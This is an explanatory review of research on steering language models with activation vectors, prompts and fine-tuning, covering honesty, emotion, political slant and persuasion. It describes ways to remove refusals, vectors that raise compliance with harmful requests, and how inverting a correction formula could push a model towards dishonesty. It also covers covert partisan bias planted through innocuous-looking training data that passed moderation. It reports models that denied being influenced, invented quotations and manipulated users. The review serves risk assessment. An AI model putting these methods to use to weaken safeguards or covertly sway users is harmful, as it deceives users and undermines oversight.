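Steering vectors can work well for shifting models toward the behavior safety researchers want. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) first used system prompts to make two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, dishonest or dismissive, then tested whether vectors could reverse this. In a typical honesty test, the system prompt told the model that it had missed a security flaw in an earlier code review and should deflect questions about it. The affected user then asked about it, and an answer that left out the failure counted as dishonest.

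The researchers built each vector from 50 training scenarios and compared three ways of applying it. The simplest adds the same vector at every token. The other two first measure where a token's activations lie along the honesty direction, a number ρ, and step in only if ρ falls below a threshold m that separates honest from dishonest examples. One of them mirrors the activations across the threshold:

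h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise,

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one. With α = 1 and a threshold of 5, a token at 3 moves to 7, a token at 4.9 moves only to 5.1, and a token at 6 stays where it is.

All three methods worked on Llama. At the best layers, a judge model gave the steered replies about 62 to 77 points out of 100 for honesty, depending on the method, and 71 to 78 for compassion. Coherence stayed between about 87 and 95. The method that adds the same vector everywhere lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability and made it repeat itself more in long conversations. Mirroring avoided most of these problems.

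The honesty vector also worked in situations unlike those used to build it. On MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, the two threshold methods raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 per cent to 81.2 and 75.5 per cent. In *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors deceive their crewmates, steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 and 80 per cent.

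Herbster and colleagues used vectors only to make the models better. Their dishonest and honest conditions differed by a single closing instruction in the system prompt, but undoing that instruction's effect took access to the activations, a set of examples and a search through the layers. In this setting, making the models dishonest took less work than correcting them, and it needed no vector. The mirroring formula also doesn't depend on which side of the threshold is honest, so reversing the inequality would push honest tokens to the dishonest side, though it is unclear how well the resulting text would read.

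### Characters and emotions

Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B is the broadest comparison of steering vectors with prompts. For each behaviour, they collected replies to 1,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 graded how strongly the replies showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
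| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can make a model more anxious or more agreeable because those traits affect how it writes about anything. To sound like Marie Curie, the model also needs facts about her life and work, which the vector does not supply. If they are right, a vector would work better for setting a general tone, such as contempt or alarm, than for impersonating a particular politician.

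Bas and Novak call the results for misaligned behaviours alarming, and steering beat prompting by a wide margin on some traits, including more than 60 points on hallucination (making things up). But its average advantage across the category is only 1.9 points, so steering must have done worse than prompting on other misaligned traits, and psychopathy was one of them. The trait scores also don't measure coherence, which averaged 49.3 across all behaviours with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. Bas and Novak acknowledge that a judge looking for a trait may reward a caricature of it. Readers are likely to notice a caricature. The study also used one small model and the same layer for every behaviour, so a more careful search might find better settings.

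The researchers also could not predict which traits would respond to steering. The gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well the steering vector worked (−0.045). Using more examples did help, because it made the direction less noisy and allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

Earlier work on steering emotional tone relied on automatic classifiers or illustrative examples, so it was unclear whether people would notice the difference. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers. The researchers built a vector for each emotion from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments and added it to every layer of an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Participants rated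 how intense the emotion was and how easy the text was to understand. Their ratings of text quality correlated closely with the automatic ones, at 0.776 on average.

At a steering strength of about 0.15, participants reliably perceived more of the intended emotion and could still follow the text. Diallo and colleagues measured the effect with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an influence accounts for once other influences are set aside. It was 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, but only 0.042 for surprise. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since disgust and fear had fewer than 900 comments each and surprise had 5,839. Disgust and fear are useful emotions for propaganda, so this is some of the better evidence that steering extends to tones a manipulator would want. But the researchers picked the model because it responded to steering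 more readily than the standard version, and the study measured what readers perceived, not what they came to believe.

Steering towards opposite emotions can give very different results. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three human raters scored text steered towards joy or anger. The tone shifted unmistakably in both cases, but joyful text scored 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while angry text scored 2.43. About 40 per cent of the recognisable words in the angry text were expletives. Coherence probably fell because steering towards anger pushed the activations into a region that the model never encountered in training. A vector that produces such text would be little use for propaganda, but weaker steering might have kept the text readable, as moderate strengths did for Diallo and colleagues.

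### Measuring the difference between directions

A fair comparison of two directions needs a common scale. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, provide one. They asked models to choose which of two groups of people to save, first with no influence and then with a short addition to the prompt that favoured one group or the other, such as a claim about what people preferred in a survey. They steered with prompts, but the same measure works for vectors. It takes the change in log-odds that each push produces:

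s(d) = ln(odds of choosing d after a push towards d) − ln(odds of choosing d before it)

In their worked example, a model saves the young 60 per cent of the time and the old 40 per cent. A push towards the young raises their share to 80 per cent. An equal push towards the old raises theirs only to 45 per cent. So

s(young) = ln(80/20) − ln(60/40) ≈ 0.98

s(old) = ln(45/55) − ln(40/60) ≈ 0.20

The asymmetry is 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78, which is negative because the model is easier to steer towards the young. Dividing by the sum of the two effects gives about −0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means that steering works equally well in both directions.

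Large asymmetries were common in the five model families that Blandfort and colleagues tested. When a model had no detectable preference at the start, it still yielded significantly more to one side in 44 per cent of cases in the life-saving task and 39 per cent in a test of social stereotypes. Initial preference accounted for at most 17 per cent of the variation in asymmetry, so a model that seems neutral when nobody pushes it may be much easier to slant one way than the other.

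Steering a model away from harmful behaviour can be easier than steering it towards it. In one part of the stereotype test, the models associated bad traits with poor people 68 per cent of the time, and it was much easier to steer them away from this stereotype than further into it.

The choice of measure can also decide which direction looks easier. Suppose a model scores 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and steering it up takes it to 90 while steering it down takes it to 40. Steering down moves the score further, by 30 points rather than 20, but steering up leaves it closer to the end of the scale, 10 points away rather than 40. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found such reversals in real models and concluded that no single number can summarise the asymmetry.

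### Why good traits have less room to grow

One cause of asymmetry is that a model cannot gain much of a trait it already has. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, a vector adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour. Suppose a model is honest 90 per cent of the time, so the log-odds of honesty are ln 9, or about 2.2. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises honesty to 98.5 per cent, a gain of 8.5 percentage points, while subtracting 2 lowers it to 55 per cent, a loss of 35 points.

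In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) changed one of Qwen3.5-4B's internal values to make a fictional texting partner warmer or more distant. They chose which value to change using eight pairs of guarded and eager replies. Three other models then rated how distant the character seemed on a scale of 1 to 5. The average ratings were between 1.5 and 1.7 without steering. Steering towards distance raised them to between 3.0 and 3.4, but steering equally hard towards warmth left them between 1.4 and 1.6, because the character was already very eager. As a side effect, the distant character sometimes refused to do maths when asked for 9 times 6.

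Safety training tends to leave little room for strengthening good traits. Zeng and colleagues checked which traits two open-weight models showed without steering. The six that both models showed were all among the seven classed as desirable. All ten undesirable traits were absent by default but responded to steering. Steering therefore has more room to make a well-behaved model worse than to make it better. Herbster and colleagues did report large improvements, but their prompts had first made the models dishonest or dismissive, which left more room to improve.

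Refusal is a particularly lopsided case. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three models of two to eight billion parameters. They measured success as a share of the room that was left:

effectiveness = (score with steering − score without) / (1 − score without)

A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 thus counts as 50 per cent. Even on this generous scale, steering against social bias achieved less than 20 per cent, while the two strongest methods for removing refusals exceeded 50 per cent on the Llama and Qwen models. The researchers did not test steering towards refusal. Without steering, the models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. Earlier work had also found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything and so renders it useless, whereas a vector that removes the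 safeguard can leave the chatbot usable. Siu and colleagues warn against reading this as a general rule about helpful and harmful steering.

Their caution is sensible, because steering can also work better in one direction than the other for attributes with no moral content. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compared how easily vectors could switch a model into English and out of it. In one Qwen model, 83 per cent of the settings worked for steering from Chinese to English without ruining the text, but only 7 per cent worked for English to Chinese. Steering into English was easier in every model tested, though the difference was usually smaller. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier. Reversing a vector does not always reverse its side effects either. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), some small positive pushes happened to improve a model's score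 on a test of general knowledge, and reversing them removed the improvement or lowered the score.

### Replies that move the wrong way

Steering that works on average can also fail on many individual questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of building vectors, each on 500 questions per behaviour. All of them moved the models in the intended direction on average, but between 29 and 43 per cent of individual answers shifted in the opposite direction. For the six least steerable behaviours, around half did. These shifts were changes in the probabilities of two answers, so not every shift would have changed the answer a user saw.

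*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to inconsistency among the pairs of examples used to build a vector. Suppose the difference in activations is (3, 0) for one pair and (−1, 0) for another. The average is (1, 0), which points the wrong way for the second pair. The vector works reliably when the differences mostly point the same way, because the behaviour is then close to a single direction. If they scatter, no single vector can suit every input, and raising the strength makes the results worse for the inputs it doesn't fit.

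Prompts can backfire too. In Blandfort and colleagues' experiments, 17.7 per cent of the significant effects in the life-saving task went against the intended direction. In one test, GPT-5.2 chose which area to evacuate first from a wildfire, and it picked a public housing zone in 86 per cent of runs. When the prompt added that people in a survey preferred to save that zone's residents, the share fell to 67 per cent. When asked afterwards about cases that had backfired, models usually recognised the attempt to influence them but denied that it had affected their choice.

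This unreliability probably hurts defenders more than manipulators. A company that relies on a vector to keep its chatbot honest needs it to work in nearly every conversation. A propagandist who generates posts in bulk can filter out the failures before publishing, either by hand or with best-of-N sampling. A manipulator who runs a live chatbot loses this advantage because users see every reply.

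### Directions that overlap with refusal

A vector can also change behaviour that its maker did not intend to change. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests. Steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 42 per cent. Adding a simple trick to the prompt raised it to 80 per cent.

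To explain this, Li and colleagues built a refusal direction r̂ from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then measured the angle between r̂ and each steering vector. Vectors that pointed partly against r̂ made the model more compliant, while those that pointed partly along r̂ made it refuse more. When the researchers combined steering with a prompt trick, this overlap accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation in the effect on compliance in all but the smallest of the six models.

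A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. A reviewer who judges vectors by their labels could approve one that weakens a model's safeguards and reject one that strengthens them.

The overlap can be subtracted before the vector is used:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂)r̂

In a toy model with two numbers, let v = (2, −1) and r̂ = (0, 1). The product v · r̂ is −1, so v⊥ = (2, −1) + (0, 1) = (2, 0), which removes the part that worked against refusal. In real models, the same subtraction typically reduced the changes in compliance by only 15 to 25 per cent. Refusal may involve more than one direction, and later layers may rebuild what the subtraction removed. The jump from 4 to 42 per cent was exceptional. Averaged over all traits and strengths, steering without a prompt trick changed that model's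 compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and by 2.5 after the subtraction.

Steering can also have side effects on how a model treats people. Siu and colleagues found that it changed reasoning performance by less than 2 percentage points on average, but could greatly alter social behaviours such as flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation. Removing refusals tended to make both worse. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, report a broader problem, in which a vector derived from one narrow task caused harmful behaviour in unrelated areas until the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent.

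Side effects can also make a model safer. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, examined a technique that adds an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that training does less to teach the model the trait. They used it while training models on examples full of invented facts. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, while the tendency to invent facts remained at 77.3 out of 100. Much of this improvement may have been the recovery of refusals that fine-tuning on such examples had weakened. With a vector for sycophancy, the effects on refusal were smaller, and their direction varied between safety tests. In each series of runs, the models' general knowledge scores varied by no more than about five percentage points,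 so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed most of the change.

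## Whether steering can give a model a political slant

A partisan text has a tone, but it also takes positions, gives arguments and cites authorities. Bas and Novak's results suggested that steering vectors work poorly when a model needs knowledge as well as a style. But language models have already been trained on a great deal of partisan writing, so a manipulator may only need to elicit what the model has learned. Researchers have used prompts, directions in the activations and fine-tuning to push models to the left or the right, but these methods differ in what else they change.

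### Prompting a model to take sides

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* tested how far a system prompt alone can shift the political positions of seven leading models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each prompt described a persona that was economically left- or right-wing, or socially libertarian or authoritarian, at one of three intensities. The models rated their agreement with 70 political statements. The persona accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent.

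The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas that were far apart. The third, the refusal rate, is more informative because models that largely resisted the personas would have refused more often. They refused only 1.19 per cent of the time, even when the prompt explicitly allowed them to.

Some combinations of views are harder to produce by prompting. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models given an authoritarian-left persona followed the "left" half much more reliably than the "authoritarian" half on social questions. The models almost always answered, so refusals do not explain the failure.

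### A partisan direction in Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the United States Congress. Tam ran each tweet through the model, recorded the activations, and trained a simple classifier to tell the parties apart. The classifier learns a direction ŵ and gives each tweet a score,

s = h · ŵ,

where h is the tweet's activations. A high score indicates a Republican author and a low one a Democrat.

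Tam reports how well the scores separate the parties as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Tam's direction reached 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets left out of the training. An ordinary steering vector, which is the difference between the two parties' average activations, reached only 0.715. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time, partly because many tweets, such as holiday greetings, have no political content.

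To test whether a direction that sorts tweets also affects what the model writes, Tam gave the model 150 openings on contested issues and pushed its activations towards one party or the other as it continued them. Given "Medicare for All would", the model praised a fairer system that covers everyone when pushed left and wrote of "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On a higher minimum wage, when pushed left it cited a study that found benefits for 41 million workers, and when pushed right it cited one that found a cost of $1,200 a year for the average family.

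In other cases, steering changed the style of the text but not its position. Both versions of a text about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but the leftward one quoted a Democratic senator and the rightward one cited medical charities. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a text about enlarging the Supreme Court. The leftward version had Barack Obama condemning the idea, while the rightward version argued that Congress may lawfully add judges. Tam selected these examples to illustrate recurring patterns, so they cannot show how often steering reverses a position or fails to work as intended.

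The steered model also invented quotations. It attributed a specific forecast of tax rises to a real Republican congressman, and other statements to well-known doctors and politicians. The speakers usually belonged to the side the steering favoured, but Tam could not trace the quotations to anything they had said. Tam considers this the most harmful effect, because readers tend to believe claims with a named source and find them hard to check. Invented quotations are also a risk for a propagandist, because the person quoted can deny the statement and a journalist can search for it. Some of the fabrication may come from disturbing the model rather than from making it partisan. When Tam removed the partisan direction instead of strengthening it, the text about the Supreme Court still had an invented newspaper byline.

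The direction also affected answers to questions that did not mention politics. Asked for the best places to move to in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Someone who saw only one of these lists would take it for ordinary advice, so the lists are closer to covert bias than the text about Medicare is. Tam found no partisan effect on recommendations for cars or home energy.

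The study covers one small model, and the direction it uses separates two American parties rather than political ideas in general. The full analysis took more than 50 hours on one high-end graphics card, but that includes breaking the direction into finer components, which steering does not require.

### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered the same Llama model with ordinary steering vectors, built from the difference between averages for liberal and conservative English texts. The steering worked, although Tam found that this kind of difference was poor at telling the parties' tweets apart.

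Gurgurov and colleagues measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The steered model's answers moved in the intended direction under all eleven wordings of the English instructions. The English vectors also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Someone who wants to slant a model in a smaller language may therefore not need political texts in that language.

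A vector from English can give the model a slant in another language but also make many of its answers there unusable. In English, the steered model gave at most 1.4 unusable answers out of 62 on average. In Turkish, steering it towards liberal answers raised the average from 0.6 to as many as 32.8. In Romanian, steering it towards conservative answers raised the average from 2.9 to as many as 37.1, more than half the test. The quality of the answers in Slovenian suffered much less.

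Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, studied eight small open-weight models and found another obstacle, which is that "left" and "right" each cover several positions. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, which the researchers class as left-wing, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for state authority, which they class as right-wing. The correlation fell to −0.17 deeper in the model. A crude push towards equality could therefore also make the model more authoritarian.

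Safety training can also partly counteract steering. Hu, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether taxing the rich has a positive or negative social effect and steered it to the political right. "Negative" became the most likely answer in the middle layers, but in the last two layers the model switched to calling the question subjective. Stronger steering can still produce a clear position, though in their example about inherited wealth it also made the text less coherent.

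### Taking a slant out

Defenders would like to use the same methods to make a model neutral, but removing a slant seems to be harder than adding one. When Tam subtracted the partisan component from the activations, the model described Senator Bernie Sanders in plain biographical terms, but its text on Medicare for All still sounded conservative and its text on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may involve several directions, that later layers may rebuild what the subtraction removed, or that training may have spread the slant throughout the model's parameters.

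In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried to reduce slant with vectors in two models of about seven billion parameters. They counted politically loaded words in each reply:

slant = (words from one side − words from the other) / all such words

A reply with three progressive keywords and one conservative keyword scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. At best, one version of the method halved the social slant but reduced the economic slant by less than 5 per cent, while another reduced the economic slant by about 30 per cent but barely changed the social one. These reductions are uncertain because a reply can favour one side without using any of the listed keywords.

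Safety training can make a model sound neutral without removing its partisan knowledge. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. Given 84 openings to continue, the earlier version often adopted the voice of its subject. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as the foundation might have, and wrote about a civil liberties group as "we". The later version gave neutral descriptions and listed arguments for both sides. Its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the original range, but the direction itself remained. If other models work the same way, someone who steers a neutral chatbot only has to undo its tendency toward balance, without teaching it partisan arguments.

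### Fine-tuning on political texts

Fine-tuning can build a political slant into the model itself. According to a summary by Gurgurov and colleagues, Rozado (2024) tested 24 models on 11 political questionnaires, found that they consistently leaned left, and showed that a limited amount of slanted training data could shift a model to a different political position. Two of the resulting models were called LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT.

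Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, attempted finer distinctions by using LoRA to train three small open-weight models towards each of five American political positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. They did this on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training separated the distant positions well. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive-left and centrist models were 7.38 points apart on average, compared with 2.44 when the researchers only prompted the original models.

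Neighbouring positions remained hard to separate. After training, the progressive and ordinary left differed by about one point, and the conservative and ordinary right by just under two. Neither difference was statistically significant. These methods could produce a recognisably left- or right-wing model, but they would give less control to someone trying to appeal to one faction of a party.

Paschalides and colleagues also found that adding explicit political instructions to the trained models helped little. This is consistent with the strong effect of prompts on GPT-5 and its rivals, because the original models in this study had not been trained to follow instructions and so probably responded poorly to prompts.

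### A slant that spreads

Openly political training data is easy to recognise, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested data that looks harmless. They had a language model answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose three times: from a free-market viewpoint, from a redistributive one and with a balance of both. The answers were factually defensible and named no parties or politicians. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on each set of answers. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All their datasets passed the service's moderation check.

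They measured the *breadth* of the resulting slant by asking about subjects that the training data did not cover, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A language model scored each reply from 0 for right-wing to 1 for left-wing. For each question, the shift is

Δ = average score after fine-tuning − average score before it.

If replies about prisons averaged 0.60 before training and 0.45 after, the shift would be −0.15, a move to the right. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

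The free-market training moved answers outside economics by an average of −0.186 and the redistributive training by +0.168. Answers on everyday subjects such as holidays and food shifted too, but answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would not have noticed the shift.

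The second measure, *amplification*, compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers into the original model's system prompt, repeated this with five different selections, and measured the shift in the same way:

amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

On economics itself, the examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, fine-tuning usually moved the model further. A developer can use prompting as a quick check for an unwanted slant before training, but the check can miss one, because fine-tuning sometimes shifted answers that prompting had not changed.

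The balanced answers served as a control, but the model trained on them also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to a model that starts on the left. Their Political Compass results show how large this effect can be. Negative numbers mean left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

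| Training data | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Redistributive economics | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Free-market economics | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Left-coded musical taste | −9.63 | −8.82 |
| Right-coded musical taste | +3.38 | +6.10 |

Training on balanced economics answers moved the model slightly further right on this test than training on free-market answers did. Some of the rightward shift may therefore come from training on any economics in this style rather than from the slant of the answers. The gap between the free-market and redistributive models is better evidence of the slant's effect, because they answered the same questions and differed only in viewpoint.

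The results are more surprising for the musical models, which Graham and colleagues trained on 100 questions about songs and artists, with answers that favoured either country music or pop and hip-hop. In a German quiz that matches voters to parties, the original GPT-4.1's answers were closest to the positions of the Greens, while the country-music model's were closest to those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament. However, the country-music training answers also contained some moral attitudes that the model could generalise from. For example, one answer recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

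A company could cause such a shift by accident. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a consultant concerned with diversity, moved GPT-4.1 about 90 per cent as far left as the 200 redistributive answers had. Developers also can't always predict the direction of the shift. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to favour certain sports teams and found that its political answers changed for no clear reason.

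Mixing in neutral data only partly reduced the political shift. Graham and colleagues added 200 ordinary questions on subjects such as programming and productivity to the 200 economics answers. The redistributive model kept about half of its shift and still leaned left in all ten categories tested, while the free-market model kept a significant shift in only two categories. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may be why the neutral data weakened the rightward shift more. The effects were also smaller in Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, where the average shifts were −0.04 and +0.09.

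### Automated scores and human readers

Most of these findings depend on quizzes or on language models acting as judges. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) points out that quizzes usually force a choice between agreeing and disagreeing, so a model that would otherwise decline to answer can look partisan. Ordinary models often avoid ideological questions when they have the option, and in *The Neutral Mask* Llama wrote balanced text whenever it was free to do so. A large shift on the Political Compass therefore shows which answer a steered model picks when it has to choose, and steering could have a smaller effect on an ordinary conversation.

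Wachter and colleagues also warn that researchers often use AI judges of ideology without validating them. Graham and colleagues checked their judge more carefully than most, comparing its scores with those of judges from three other companies and finding correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The pattern also held in multiple-choice tests that needed no judge. One of these tests compared the model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans in American surveys. The original model was slightly closer to the Democrats, free-market training almost erased that difference, and redistributive training increased it.

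These checks make it unlikely that the shift is an artefact of one judge. But several language models can agree on a slant that human readers would miss, or overlook one that readers would find obvious. Diallo and colleagues had people rate steered text and showed that readers perceived the intended emotion. The scores for political slant show only that the text changed, not whether it changes readers' opinions.

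### How well a slant can be controlled

Steering works almost as well for open propaganda as it does for harmless attributes. A prompt can shift the political slant of leading models a long way, and a small graphics card is enough to train a smaller model to argue for one side. Both kinds of steering also misfire on individual questions and change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Spillover into other subjects matters more to someone who wants the slant to stay hidden. If a company trained its chatbot on free-market answers to make it favour low taxes, the chatbot could also start making claims about race and intelligence. Graham and colleagues obtained such replies from their free-market models, and arguments for political violence from a redistributive one, mostly by asking leading questions. The free-market model even became more extreme on questions designed to bring out hard-left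 views, scoring 0.31 out of 1 compared with 0.11 for the original. A single screenshot of such an answer could expose the company. Spillover also gives an auditor more subjects in which to look for a slant, although a mild preference in travel advice might go unnoticed for a long time.

In Graham and colleagues' comparison with prompting, five examples moved GPT-4.1 most of the way on economics, and the free-market examples had little effect on most other subjects. Someone who wants a slant on a single issue may therefore get better control from a hidden system prompt than from fine-tuning, without paying for training.

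## Whether a steered model changes people's minds

Most experiments on whether chatbots change opinions ask participants for their views before and after a conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot given a short instruction to persuade changes people's views substantially when they set out to discuss a political question with it, but has almost no effect when it slips its arguments into conversations about other topics.

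### Attempts to persuade

Steering a model towards a sinister character does not reliably make it argue more. Chang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B would try to persuade users without being asked to. They gave it 600 claims, from plain facts to conspiracy theories, each with a message from a simulated user who doubted the claim. A second language model judged whether each reply tried to win the user over.

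Steering vectors for evil, sycophancy or hallucination made the model display the trait, but it attempted persuasion about as often as before, slightly more on some kinds of claim and slightly less on others. Even a vector built from 36 pairs of persuasive and unpersuasive replies on the test's own topics made little difference. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After training on roughly 1,000 honest arguments about everyday matters, the model argued for conspiracy claims 59 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. It also argued for plainly harmful acts in 4 per cent of cases, which the original model had never done. A company that trains a chatbot to sell or advise could therefore end up with one that argues for things it was never trained to defend.

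The study used one small model, and the judge counted only arguments in favour of a claim, so a model that argued harder against a conspiracy theory got no credit for it. The vectors' failure is also not very reassuring, because a manipulator can ask for persuasion in the prompt, and models often comply even on harmful topics.

A model that behaves more manipulatively does not necessarily change more minds. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided arguments. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the prompt called for such cues, compared with 8.8 per cent when the prompt gave it only a covert goal. Both versions changed opinions on policy more often than the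 cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The explicit instruction did help on some measures for the other topics, making people more likely to strengthen their existing views about an investment and to reverse their preference between two supplements.

Participants changed their beliefs less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting. Still, they suggest that the fearful text Diallo and colleagues produced with vectors may not be persuasive.

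### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that had instructions to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured

effect = average final agreement after a persuasive conversation − average final agreement without one.

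If the two groups finish at 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

Steering by best-of-N sampling increased persuasion much more than steering by fine-tuning. For best-of-N sampling, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would move the participant, and used it to choose from at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

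Choosing among replies helped the leading closed models less, adding 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their replies vary less and give the reward model fewer distinct options to select from. The method is also more expensive than it looks. Generating 12 replies costs little, but the reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions. Its owner can then reuse it on other models, as the researchers did when they improved Llama with a scorer based on GPT-4o.

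Prompting needed no such data. Telling the model to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence produced 10.60. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

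The most persuasive prompts made the model produce the most checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Prompts are therefore probably more useful to persuaders than steering vectors, since a vector that makes a model warm or angry adds no facts to its argument.

### More claims, fewer of them true

Methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the models' claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of claims counted as accurate. When the prompt asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims counted as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. Other changes had the following effects, in percentage points.

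| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent facts | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling the model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more convincing. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, false claims did not add to persuasion. A model that has to produce many claims seems to run out of accurate ones. The fine-tuning row shows that accuracy can rise without making the model less persuasive.

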